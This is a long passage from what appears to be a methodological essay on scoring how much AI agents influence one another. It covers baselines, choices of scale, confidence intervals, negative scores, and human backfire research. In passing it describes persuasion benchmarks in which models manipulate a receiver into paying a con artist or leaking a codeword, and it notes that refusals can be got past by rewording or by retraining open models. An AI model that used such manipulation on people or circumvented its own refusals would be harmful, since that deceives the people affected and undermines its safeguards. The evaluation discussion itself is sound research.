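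Another test measured synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from both of their current guesses together. Here the conclusion depended on what Riedl removed from the guesses before shuffling. One version removed each agent's linear trend. The other removed the behaviour of a simulated agent that simply searches by halving the range and ignores everyone else. With guesses sorted into three levels, the p-values for synergy above zero were:

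| Instructions | Linear trend removed | Simulated search removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two versions give opposite answers for every condition. Riedl considers the simulated search the stricter test and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That is a reasonable view, since agents that all react to "too high" will move together without considering one another, and a linear trend can't capture this back-and-forth. But shuffling alone then didn't give the right chance baseline, and the evaluator also needed a model of how agents respond to shared feedback.

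### Gross and net change

Signed measures avoid the upward bias, but they can hide real changes that cancel. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions, debate for three rounds and take a majority vote. They call it a collapse when a correct initial majority becomes a wrong final one, and a correction when the reverse happens. For one panel of GLM-4.6 models, the results on 200 questions were:

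| | Final majority correct | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial majority correct | 146 | 6 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, a net loss of one question, but 11 questions (5.5%) changed between right and wrong. In a larger test on 1,000 questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an accuracy of 47.2% both before and after debate. The majority answer went from correct to wrong on 87 questions and from wrong to correct on 42, and movements into and out of ties made up the difference. A net change of zero therefore doesn't show that debate had no influence.

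The sign of a small net change can also depend on minor decisions about the data. On 198 difficult science questions, Mistral Small 4 had 20 collapses and 21 corrections, a net gain of one. Excluding four questions without a valid initial majority changed this to a net loss of one.

Counting every change as influence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate (0.71 and 0.73), but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.2%. Counting only harmful changes is no better, because it leaves out corrections. Across 6,525 debates, keeping every initial majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections.

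Gross change also needs a baseline. Suppose that on 22 of the 200 GLM-4.6 questions, the majority was equally likely to be right or wrong each time the panel answered, and that it never changed on the others. Asking the panel twice without a debate would produce an average of 5.5 collapses and 5.5 corrections, the same total of 11. The table alone therefore can't show whether debate caused those changes.

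In other experiments, Li and colleagues address this with a reflection control they call private revision. In one comparison on 200 questions, debate and private revision each got three right that the other got wrong, so the net difference was again zero. Across 12 larger tests, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. Much of that gap came from the ties. When the researchers gave ties the credit that a random tie-break would earn on average, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate.

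Influence can also leave accuracy almost unchanged while making agents' errors depend on one another. Batra and colleagues measured this by converting ρ, the correlation between three agents' correctness, into an effective number of independent voters:

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The equivalent number of independent voters is 3 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, this number was 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

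## From a baseline to a reported score: scaling, ranking and uncertainty

An evaluator can combine an observed rate with its baseline in several ways, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose receiver 1 reaches the sender's answer 10% of the time without a message and 40% of the time with one. Receiver 2 goes from 60% to 80%.

| Scale | Calculation | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | More influenced |
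|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Observed − baseline | 30 points | 20 points | Receiver 1 |
| Ratio | Observed / baseline | 4.0 | 1.33 | Receiver 1 |
| Odds ratio | Observed odds / baseline odds | 6.0 | 2.67 | Receiver 1 |
| Share of headroom | (Observed − baseline) / (1 − baseline) | 0.33 | 0.50 | Receiver 2 |

Headroom is the distance between the baseline and the maximum, so the last row is the corrected score from the first section.

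### What each scale assumes

A score compares receivers fairly only if the same influence would produce the same score at any baseline. Each scale therefore carries an assumption about how influence works:

- **Difference:** a message adds the same number of adoptions per 100 questions, whatever the baseline.
- **Ratio:** a message multiplies the chance of adoption.
- **Odds ratio:** a message multiplies the odds. In percentage points, its effect is then largest on receivers near 50% and small on those near 0% or 100%.
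- **Share of headroom:** a message wins over a fixed share of the cases that would not otherwise have ended in adoption, and loses none of the others.

Applying receiver 1's effect to receiver 2's baseline of 60% shows how far these assumptions diverge. A constant difference and a constant odds ratio both predict 90%, a constant share of headroom predicts 73%, and a constant ratio predicts an impossible 240%. Receiver 2 actually reached 80%, between the predictions of 73% and 90%.

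The ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Receiver 1 fails to adopt the sender's answer 90% of the time without the message and 60% with it, a ratio of 0.67. Receiver 2's rates are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 0.50, so receiver 2 changed more by this count. The share of headroom is 1 minus this non-adoption ratio. Switching outcomes inverts an odds ratio (6 becomes 1/6), so it can't change which receiver ranks higher.

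Odds ratios have a different weakness when an evaluator pools questions. Suppose a message multiplies the odds of adoption by 6 on every question, and the baseline is 10% for half the questions and 90% for the rest. Adoption rises to 40% on the first half and 98% on the second. Overall, it rises from 50% to 69%, an odds ratio of only 2.2. Two evaluations could therefore report different odds ratios for the same effect if only one mixed easy and hard questions. Differences don't have this problem, because the overall difference is the average of the per-question differences.

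An evaluator can test these assumptions by using the same sender at several baselines and checking which score stays roughly constant. Without such a test, it is safest to publish both rates so readers can calculate all four scores.

### Headroom on a five-point scale

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, use a headroom scale for conversations between language models. The sender always argues for a claim. The receiver rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) before and after the conversation. If the ratings are s₀ and s₁, the score is

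(s₁ − s₀) / (5 − s₀) if agreement rises or stays the same

(s₁ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1) if agreement falls

A receiver that starts at 5 can't rise, so the second formula applies, and the receiver scores 0 if it stays at 5. All scores lie between −1 and 1. Bozdag and colleagues normalise because receivers that start opposed have more room to rise, which would make raw changes hard to compare between receivers or topics. They also publish the raw changes.

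The value of one point depends heavily on where the receiver starts:

| First rating | One point up | One point down | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | Impossible | |
| 2 | +0.33 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| 3 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 5 | Impossible | −0.25 | |

Moving a receiver from "support" to "completely support" scores three times as much as moving one from "oppose" to "neutral", though many people would consider the second change more important.

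The last column shows that random changes don't necessarily average to zero. Without any influence, a receiver that starts at 4 and drifts up or down by one point with equal probability scores +0.33 on average, while one that starts at 2 scores −0.33. The first ratings in the study clustered at 2 and 4, and their averages ranged from 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku to 3.41 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the two errors won't cancel equally well for every receiver. Regression to the mean would work in the opposite direction, making a receiver at 4 more likely to fall than to rise. A re-ask control scored with the same formula would show the net effect.

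Bozdag and colleagues checked whether receivers gave stable ratings by asking for each rating five more times. For four of the five models, the repeated ratings hardly varied (their average standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.12). But the most common repeated rating matched the first rating on only 57% to 75% of claims. For Llama-3.1-8B it matched on 16%, and the first rating differed from the average of the repeats by 1.13 points. The researchers conclude that most of the models hold consistent opinions. That seems right for the repeated ratings, but the score uses the first rating, which often differed from them.

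Comparisons between senders are safer because every sender starts from the same recorded first message and rating for a given claim and receiver.

### Normalised gain in physics teaching

Physics teachers have argued about the headroom scale for decades. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. He measured each course by its normalised gain, the rise in the class average divided by the largest possible rise:

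g = (final % − initial %) / (100 − initial %)

A class that goes from 40% to 60% has a gain of 20/60, or 0.33. Hake later pointed out that Hovland and colleagues had already defined this measure in 1949.

The 14 traditional courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 courses with more discussion and hands-on work averaged 0.48. Hake defended the scale by showing that, across the courses, normalised gain had almost no correlation with the initial score (+0.02), while raw gain correlated with it at −0.49 and the final score at +0.55. Normalised gain therefore seemed to allow comparisons between classes that started at very different levels.

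Later findings on this are mixed. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), a study of about 50,000 students, found no correlation between initial scores and normalised gain after adjusting for the test and teaching method. It also cites an earlier study by Coletta and Phillips that found a correlation of 0.63 across 38 classes.

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found a correlation of 0.43 in 89 science and mathematics courses. They compared normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the standard deviation of the scores. In the 43 courses where they could compare men and women, men had the larger normalised gain in 33 but the larger d in only 22. Men started with higher scores in 41 of these courses. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in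 favour of groups with high initial scores.

The two measures disagree partly because of arithmetic. Suppose men go from 50% to 65% and women from 30% to 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. Cohen's d is 0.75 for both, but normalised gain is 0.30 for men and 0.21 for women. This difference is a bias only if 15 points represent the same amount of learning at both levels, which can't be determined from the test scores. Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, replied that variables missing from the analysis explain the apparent bias. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defend the scale as an estimate of a learning rate, the share of the remaining gap that a student closes. For influence, this amounts to assuming that a message changes the outcome in a fixed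 share of the remaining cases.

Another criticism of normalised gain, that it assumes no right answers become wrong, applies directly to adoption rates. *Losing it* (Miller, Lasry and colleagues, 2010) examined this objection. Like the corrected score, normalised gain shows only the net change. According to *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), losses were fairly common, but the research couldn't determine whether students had forgotten something or had guessed right the first time. Evaluators face the same uncertainty when a receiver abandons the sender's answer.

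Researchers also have to choose whether to calculate the gain from class averages or to average the gains of individual students. McKagan and colleagues report that the results can differ by as much as 10% and that many papers don't make clear which method they used. Averaging individual gains is riskier for two reasons:

- **Large losses dominate.** A student who falls from 90% to 70% has a gain of −2, which cancels four students with gains of +0.50. In 2007 Marx and Cummings proposed dividing losses by the largest possible loss, which would make this student's score −0.22. Bozdag and colleagues' formula has the same form.
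- **Noise lowers the average.** Suppose a student's true level rises from 60% to 80%, a gain of 0.50, but errors make the initial score 40% or 80% with equal probability. The measured gain is then 0.67 or 0, an average of 0.33. Navarrete and colleagues identify this downward bias.

In *Beyond Normalized Gain*, Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) propose reporting results separately for students with different levels of preparation. An evaluator of agents could likewise group questions by baseline and report the two rates for each group, which avoids relying on one scale for all baselines.

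### When a baseline can change a ranking

If every sender in a comparison has the same baseline, all four scales rank the senders in order of observed adoption rate, because each scale rises with that rate when the baseline is fixed. Rankings can change when the baselines differ.

Suppose sender A has an adoption rate of 40% and sender B has a rate of 35%, each with its own receivers. With a uniform baseline of 25%, A scores +0.20 and B scores +0.13. If a re-ask control gives baselines of 30% for A's receivers and 16% for B's, the scores become +0.14 and +0.23, and B ranks above A.

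Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, found such changes in a different field. A clustering divides a set of items into groups. The Rand index measures how similar two clusterings are, by counting the share of all pairs of items that both clusterings treat alike, either by putting the two items together or by keeping them apart. Researchers usually correct the index for chance with the same formula as the corrected score. The correction requires a model of what a random clustering looks like:

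| Random model | What it keeps fixed |
|---|---|
| Permutation | The number of groups and their sizes |
| Fixed number | The number of groups |
| All clusterings | Only the number of items |

Gates and Ahn compared four clusterings of 20 items in all six possible pairs. Two of the clusterings had four groups each and differed in the position of one item. The other two had ten groups each, equal in size in one and very unequal in the other. The ranking of the pairs changed with the random model. The permutation model ranked some comparisons with the unequal clustering higher because it kept that clustering's unusual group sizes in every random version. The all-clusterings model gave the same ranking as the uncorrected index because its baseline depends only on the number of items, which was the same for every pair.

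The effect also appeared in real data. Gates and Ahn ran a standard clustering algorithm 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits and compared each result with the correct grouping. The list of the ten best runs depended on which of two random models they used. They argue that the random model should fix the number of groups but not their sizes, because the algorithm does the same. They also recommend leaving the correct grouping unchanged and randomising only the algorithm's result. An evaluator could apply this to agents by leaving the sender's answers unchanged and randomising only the receiver's.

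A corrected score also depends on the maximum in its denominator. Researchers have proposed several maximum values for mutual information, another similarity measure, and Gates and Ahn found that switching between them also changed rankings. The corrected score for influence assumes a maximum of 1. If a receiver's safety training prevents it from adopting 20% of the sender's answers, its true maximum is 0.8, and the score understates the share of possible changes that occurred.

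### Nine evaluations of the same fifteen models

Persuasion evaluations can rank models differently for reasons other than their baselines. In October 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* compared nine published methods on the same fifteen models. The tasks included changing a receiver's opinion on a social issue, talking it into donating money to a con artist, and getting it to say a secret codeword without noticing. GPT-4.1-mini was the receiver in every method that needed one.

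The researchers compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Across the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the mean correlation was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 when the researchers allowed for the choice of models. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Noise in the scores explains little of the low agreement, since correcting for it raised the mean correlation only to 0.29. Agreement was weakest among the five most advanced models, where the mean correlation was 0.00.

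A missing baseline can't explain much of the disagreement either. Within each method, all fifteen models faced the same receiver and the same items, so they shared a baseline. Subtracting it would have left their order unchanged. For example, one method counts how often the receiver gives a false answer after reading a model's argument for it. The receiver might sometimes give that answer without the argument, but it would do so equally often whichever model was being tested.

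The type of task seems to matter more. The five methods based on open persuasion had a mean correlation of 0.56 with one another, compared with 0.03 for the three that required manipulation. Methods also agreed more with others that scored the same kind of result, whether a change or comparison or an outcome on its own (0.36 within these two groups, 0.17 between them). However, the researchers tried eighteen such groupings on only eight methods, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

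### Is a refusal zero influence or missing data?

Some models refused to attempt the manipulative tasks, and the comparison's main analysis scored each refusal as zero. Excluding refusals and empty responses raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from excluding Claude-Fable-5.1's results on the codeword game, where it refused every round.

The case for scoring refusals as zero is that the evaluation should describe the model people will use, and a model that refuses has persuaded nobody. If refusals were dropped, a model that refused 99 requests and succeeded on the hundredth would have a perfect score. Physics teaching has a similar problem. McKagan and colleagues note a criticism that normalised gain makes a course look more effective if the students who would have scored badly have dropped out.

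The case for treating refusals as missing is that they reflect a model's willingness rather than its ability. Someone may find wording that gets past the refusal, or retrain an open model to stop refusing. A low score caused by refusals would then give false reassurance about what the model could do.

The comparison gave strong evidence that the two can diverge. In the false-answer task, models often declined indirectly by correcting the claim they had been told to support. GPT-5.6-Sol did this in 64% of its texts. The fifteen models declined, directly or indirectly, in 12% to 84% of their texts, and those that declined more often scored lower (rank correlation −0.81). When the researchers counted only texts that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The method's mean correlation with the other reliable methods rose from −0.26 to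 0.38.

Zero influence is also different from zero adoption. Suppose a sender faces 100 disagreements and refuses to argue in 60, and the receiver adopts its answer in 20 of the other 40. The re-ask baseline is 16% for all 100 disagreements.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Adoption rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every refusal as no adoption | 20% | +0.05 |
| Ask the receiver again without a message | 29.6% | +0.16 |
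| Leave the refusals out | 50% | +0.40 |

The top row is too low because some receivers would have reached the sender's answer anyway. Under this rule, a sender that refused every time would score −0.19 even though it influenced nobody. The middle row counts refusals as zero influence, and its score is willingness times ability, 40% × 0.40. This is exact only if the baseline is the same for the questions the sender refused and those it attempted.

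Leaving out refusals also creates a selection problem. A model may refuse the most harmful requests, which could be the hardest to argue for, so its remaining questions may be unusually easy. Comparing models only on questions they all attempted avoids this but can leave little data. In one of the nine methods, this restriction reduced the usable questions from 185 to 77, and the reliability of the scores fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

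Neither rule is right for every purpose, so an evaluator should report the refusal rate, the score with refusals counted as zero influence, and the score for attempts alone. The score with refusals included describes the deployed model. To estimate ability, a developer can test a version from before the final safety training, as OpenAI has done for its persuasion tests. The choice of rule matters more for some tasks than for others. Bozdag and colleagues excluded conversations that failed because of refusals or formatting errors, but still obtained usable conversations for more than 96% of opinion claims and 99% of false claims.

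### The baseline is also an estimate

A control run has a limited number of trials, so its result contains sampling error. In the first section's example, the receiver adopted the sender's answer on 60 of 200 questions after the real message (30%) and on 44 of 200 after a placebo (22%). If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) = 0.044

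The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −1 to 17. An evaluator who treated 22% as exact would drop the second term under the root and get an interval from 2 to 14, which wrongly appears to rule out zero.

| Scale | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval | Value for no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 8 points | −1 to 17 | 0 |
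| Ratio | 1.36 | 0.97 to 1.91 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 1.52 | 0.97 to 2.39 | 1 |
| Share of headroom | +0.10 | −0.01 to +0.20 | 0 |

Changing the scale doesn't make the evidence stronger. All four intervals just include the value for no influence.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% level, the evaluator would need about 470 trials in each arm:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.08² ≈ 470

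If messages are expensive to produce, extra control trials can narrow the interval. With 200 message trials and 1,000 control trials, the interval for the same two rates would run from about 1 to 15.

The share of headroom becomes very uncertain when the baseline is high, because the denominator is small and a few chance adoptions in the control run change it a lot. If adoption rises from 90% to 93%, with 200 trials in each arm, the score is +0.30 but its interval extends from about −0.35 to +0.64.

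Several senders often share one control run. If its estimate is 3 points too low, every sender's effect looks 3 points too large. This error doesn't change the differences between senders, but it may be the only reason they all appear to have some influence.

### Pairing, repeated questions and resampling

The calculation above assumes that the two arms are independent. An evaluator can usually get a more precise estimate by running the message and the placebo on the same questions, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel. Only questions with different outcomes in the two runs affect the estimated difference. Suppose the receiver adopts the sender's answer on 34 questions in both runs, on 26 only after the message and on 10 only after the placebo. The rates are still 30% and 22%, but the interval for the difference narrows to between 2 and 14 points.

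Repeating questions has the opposite effect if the evaluator counts every repetition as independent. Two hundred trials might consist of 20 questions asked ten times each. If ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between questions, and each question has m trials, the effective number of trials is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 200 trials provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. If the two arms use different sets of 20 questions, the interval for the 8-point difference extends about 16 points on each side. Repeating the same questions more times would measure them more precisely but would add little information about other questions.

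Joint resampling, a form of the bootstrap, handles both problems without a separate formula for each scale:

1. Draw questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
2. For each question drawn, take all its trials from both the message arm and the control arm.
3. Recalculate the observed rate, the baseline and the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

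Each draw includes both arms, which preserves the pairing and lets the baseline vary along with the observed rate. Keeping all the trials for a question together avoids counting repetitions as new questions. If the arms use different questions, the evaluator resamples each arm separately but still recalculates both rates in every draw.

The comparison of nine methods resampled whole questions in this way because its false-answer task used eleven persuasion strategies on each of 120 questions, for 1,320 attempts per model. In each of 500 resamples, the researchers calculated the mean correlation with refusals included and excluded. Excluding refusals raised the correlation by 0.09, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14.

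That interval covers only uncertainty about the items. Every resample used the same fifteen models, and since one model's refusals in one game caused more than half of the increase, a different set of models could give a very different figure. Resampling items also leaves out uncertainty about conditions that stay fixed. The task of persuading someone to eat less meat used two simulated personalities, and the model rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.30. The interval for the combined score doesn't indicate how the models would rank with a third personality.

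Ranking models also calls for a different sample-size calculation from detecting influence. The researchers ran a pilot with five models and estimated the variance between models, B, and the variance between items within a model, W. With n items, the reliability of a model's average score is

B / (B + W/n)

They aimed for 0.90, which requires n = 9W/B. If adoption rates are around 30% and differ between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, W is about 0.21 and B is 0.01, so each model needs about 190 items. With a standard deviation of 5 points, each would need about 760.

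## What a negative score means

A corrected score is negative when receivers end with the sender's answer less often than the baseline predicts. The most obvious cause is backfire, where the sender's message drives receivers away from its answer. Four other causes can also make the score negative, and an evaluator needs a different observation to identify each one.

| Explanation | What happened | Observation that would identify it |
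|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | By chance, the control run had more adoptions than the message run | In a larger repeat, the score moves to about zero or becomes positive |
| Baseline set too high | Without a message, receivers adopt the answer less often than the baseline assumes | A measured control rate lies below the assumed baseline, and the score against it is no longer negative |
| Regression to the mean | The evaluator selected receivers whose first answers were, by chance, unusually close to the sender's | Receivers selected in the same way move just as far without a message |
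| Visible earlier answer | The receiver saw its own first answer and stuck to it | The same movement appears when the receiver sees its own answer and no message |
| Backfire | The message drove the receiver away | Receivers move further away than in a control that matches everything except the message |

Sampling error alone could explain the score of −0.08 in the first section's example. The receiver adopted the sender's answer on 30% of 200 questions after the message and on 35% after reflection. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the score runs from about −0.23 to +0.06. With a 5-point gap, the interval would exclude zero only if each run had at least about 670 trials. CoevolveSim's average of −0.001 for identical agents was also indistinguishable from zero.

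The sign of the score also depends on the baseline. The same 30% scored +0.17 against the re-ask control, so the negative score against reflection doesn't show that the message pushed anyone away.

### How far below zero a score can go

The lowest possible adoption rate is zero. Putting that into the corrected score gives its lower limit:

(0 − b) / (1 − b) = −b / (1 − b)

Here b is the baseline. The upper limit is always 1, but the lower limit falls quickly as the baseline rises.

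| Baseline | Lowest possible score | Adoption rate that scores −0.33 | Share of expected adoptions lost at −0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.33 | 0% | All |
| 50% | −1.00 | 33% | One third |
| 75% | −3.00 | 67% | One ninth |

Negative scores are not comparable across baselines. A score of −0.33 means that adoption is zero if the baseline is 25%, but only 8 points below the baseline if the baseline is 75%. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the strong side scored −0.55 when it spoke last, against a baseline of 73.4%. The lowest possible score at that baseline is −2.76, so the strong side won only about a fifth fewer contests than the baseline predicted, a smaller relative drop than a score of −0.33 represents at a 25% baseline.

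A receiver that never changes its answer gets the lowest possible score even though the message had no influence on it. With four options and a uniform baseline of 25%, it scores −0.33. A receiver that would have chosen the sender's answer a quarter of the time without the message, but never does after reading it, gets the same score. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measured control.

Averaging scores across receivers makes the problem worse. Suppose three receivers each have a baseline of 25%, and a message raises their adoption rates by 22.5 points, for a score of +0.30 each. A fourth has a baseline of 75%, and its adoption rate falls by 22.5 points, for a score of −0.90. The average score is zero, although adoption rose by an average of about 11 points.

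An evaluator could instead divide falls by the baseline, which would give the share of expected adoptions that the message prevented. The fourth receiver would then score −0.30, and no score could go below −1. But like Bozdag and colleagues' two-part formula, this can bias the average score. At a baseline of 75%, a chance rise of 5 points would score +0.20 and a chance fall of 5 points would score −0.07, so noise alone would average above zero. Publishing the observed rate and the baseline avoids both problems.

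The lower limit also assumes that the rate can fall to zero, which isn't true of kappa. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's lopsided table, the raters say yes to 90% and 85% of cases, so they must agree on at least 75%. Their kappa therefore can't go below −0.14, although the formula would give −3.5 if agreement were zero.

### Negative weights of advice

Psychologists who study how people use advice have the same difficulty with numerical estimates. Their usual measure is the weight of advice:

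weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

This weight is another name for the signed shift from the first section, so a negative weight means the final estimate moved away from the advice.

Researchers sometimes set negative weights to zero, on the grounds that nobody can give advice less than no weight. This removes the downward half of the noise and keeps the upward half. Suppose people estimate the length of a bridge before and after hearing an adviser's figure, and random error makes each final estimate 10 metres too high or 10 metres too low, with equal probability:

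| True weight | Distance to the advice | Two possible measured weights | Average | Average with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 metres | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 20 metres | +0.50 and −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 40 metres | +0.35 and −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 0.50 | 40 metres | +0.75 and +0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bias is largest for people who ignore the advice and disappears for those who move halfway toward it. It also grows as the advice gets closer to the first estimate, because the same error is then a larger share of the distance between them. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that people pay more attention to advice that is close to their own estimate.

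Subtracting a control group's average doesn't remove the bias, even if the control group's negative scores are also set to zero. In the table, receivers with a true weight of 0.10 average 0.175 after this change, and uninfluenced receivers average 0.125. The difference is 0.05, half the true value. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any real backfire. If a message moves half the receivers by +0.30 and the other half by −0.30, the average becomes +0.15 instead of 0.

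However, keeping the negative values can bias the average downward, because errors in the initial estimate affect these weights the same way they affect students' individual gains. Suppose a person's stable estimate is 100 and the advice is 140. The first answer is 90 or 110 by chance, and the final answer is 100. The weights are then 10/50 and −10/30, which average −0.07. Dividing total movement by total distance gives 0/80, or zero, so this ratio is a better summary when the advice lies well to one side of the first answers.

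### Do corrections backfire in people?

The best-known evidence of backfire comes from research on political misinformation. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports a 2005 experiment in which 130 American students read a mock news article where President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For a random group of students, the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

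Among the 33 conservatives, agreement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, it was 22% without and 13% with.

Each student gave only one rating, so neither regression to the mean nor a visible earlier answer can explain the result. Nyhan and Reifler chose this design because asking people both before and after the correction would make them more likely to stick to their first answer, which would weaken any effect of the correction, including backfire.

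Sampling error is harder to rule out with 33 people. If about half of them read the correction, the 95% interval for the 32-point rise runs from roughly 0 to 65 points. An analysis of all 130 students on the full five-point scale gave stronger evidence that the correction's effect depended on ideology (p < 0.01). But when the researchers retested the weapons claim on 197 students in 2006, with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. They suggested that conservatives might have stopped relying on the weapons argument or come to care less about the war, or that the new wording mattered.

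Larger studies then failed to find the effect. In 2016 the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter presented a study of 8,100 people and 36 topics. They detected backfire on one topic, the Iraqi weapons, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). That single result is weak evidence by itself, because at the usual 5% significance level about one in 40 ineffective corrections will appear to backfire by chance. The version Wood and Porter published in 2019 covered more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and found no correction that triggered backfire. Corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) on the psychology blog Mind Hacks.

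Group averages could still hide individuals who move the wrong way. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues counted those individuals in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022). Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction after each first rating, while a control group did not. The researchers defined an item's backfire rate as the share of people whose belief rose by at least two points.

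| | People | Belief rose after a correction | Belief rose without a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 388 | 13% | 24% |
| Experiment 2 | 532 | 14% | 25% |

(The article's text attaches the two figures for Experiment 2 to the wrong groups, which contradicts its own statement that belief rose more often in the control group.)

Belief rose almost twice as often in the control group, who read no corrections, as in people who read them. Without that comparison, a rate of 13% or 14% would look like a minority who reacted against the corrections. The backfire rate reached about a third on some items, but it was not significantly higher than the control rate on any item.

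Noise easily produces such rises. If random changes between two ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of people's ratings will rise by 2 points or more. With a standard deviation of 4, about 31% will. More noise therefore produces more apparent backfire, as it does in any tally that counts rises separately from falls.

If backfire comes from measurement error, unreliable items should backfire most often, and they did. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured each item's reliability by correlating the control group's two ratings. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Items that people considered important were no more likely to backfire. In the second experiment, the items that people believed least at the start backfired most. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, while a defence of cherished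 beliefs would produce the opposite.

The control group was not perfectly neutral. Reading a claim twice can make it seem truer, and average belief in that group rose slightly. So the researchers also compared the corrected group's later ratings with the control group's first ratings. Belief was still about 1.2 standard deviations lower after a correction in each experiment. The reason for the low reliability is less certain. Some items may have been poor measures, but people may also have had no settled opinion on unfamiliar claims. Novelty and reliability were too closely related across 21 items to separate their effects.

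Earlier research shows the same pattern. In a review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from outcomes measured with a single question. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* therefore used several questions for each outcome, and it failed to replicate an earlier report that correcting vaccine myths had backfired.

Backfire may still happen. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, people who had reason to distrust a correction relied more on the false claim in their written answers. One participant reasoned that if the government denied that a sports arena had caused its deficit, the arena probably had. But the effect didn't appear on the experiment's rating scales. Comparison with a control group also gives only a net result, so a few people could have reacted against a correction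 without changing the overall direction of the score.

### Negative shifts in debates with a model

Studies of AI persuasion can repeat the early mistake if they lack a control. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people took part in 198 interactions, either debating GPT-4o-mini or reading an argument. They rated their agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale before and after each interaction. The researchers interpreted movement away from the argument as reinforcement of the person's initial opinion.

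However, 43.75% of these negative shifts came from the 8% of interactions in which the person started at the neutral midpoint and so had no opinion to reinforce. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. When people leaned one way, the model argued for the other side, so any drift towards the middle counted as persuasion. People who started in the middle could drift either way, and about half of that drift would count as negative.

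The debate format could also have contributed. Neutral participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that coming up with arguments may strengthen a person's position. A control group that wrote the same arguments and received no replies would have shown how much of the movement came from the writing.

### When the receiver can see its own answer

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues reported frequent backfire among seven open-weight models in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (October 2026). The models gave short texts one of two labels, such as sarcastic or literal. In the first round, a receiver labelled each text ten times without help and explained its answers. In the second round, it saw one of those answers and a sender's opposite answer, both with explanations, and chose a label again.

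The study measured how much the probability of the sender's label changed between rounds. It called an increase influence and a decrease backfire, and averaged the two separately. With llama-70b as the sender, qwen-72b had a backfire score of −0.58 on the sarcasm task. With the roles reversed, llama-70b scored −0.27.

The two rounds differ in more than the sender's message. The receiver sees one of its earlier answers in the second round but none in the first. To test how much this matters, Laustsen and colleagues removed the receiver's answer from the second round. In a separate test, they kept both labels but removed both explanations.

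| What the second round showed | qwen-72b: influence | qwen-72b: backfire | llama-70b: influence | llama-70b: backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
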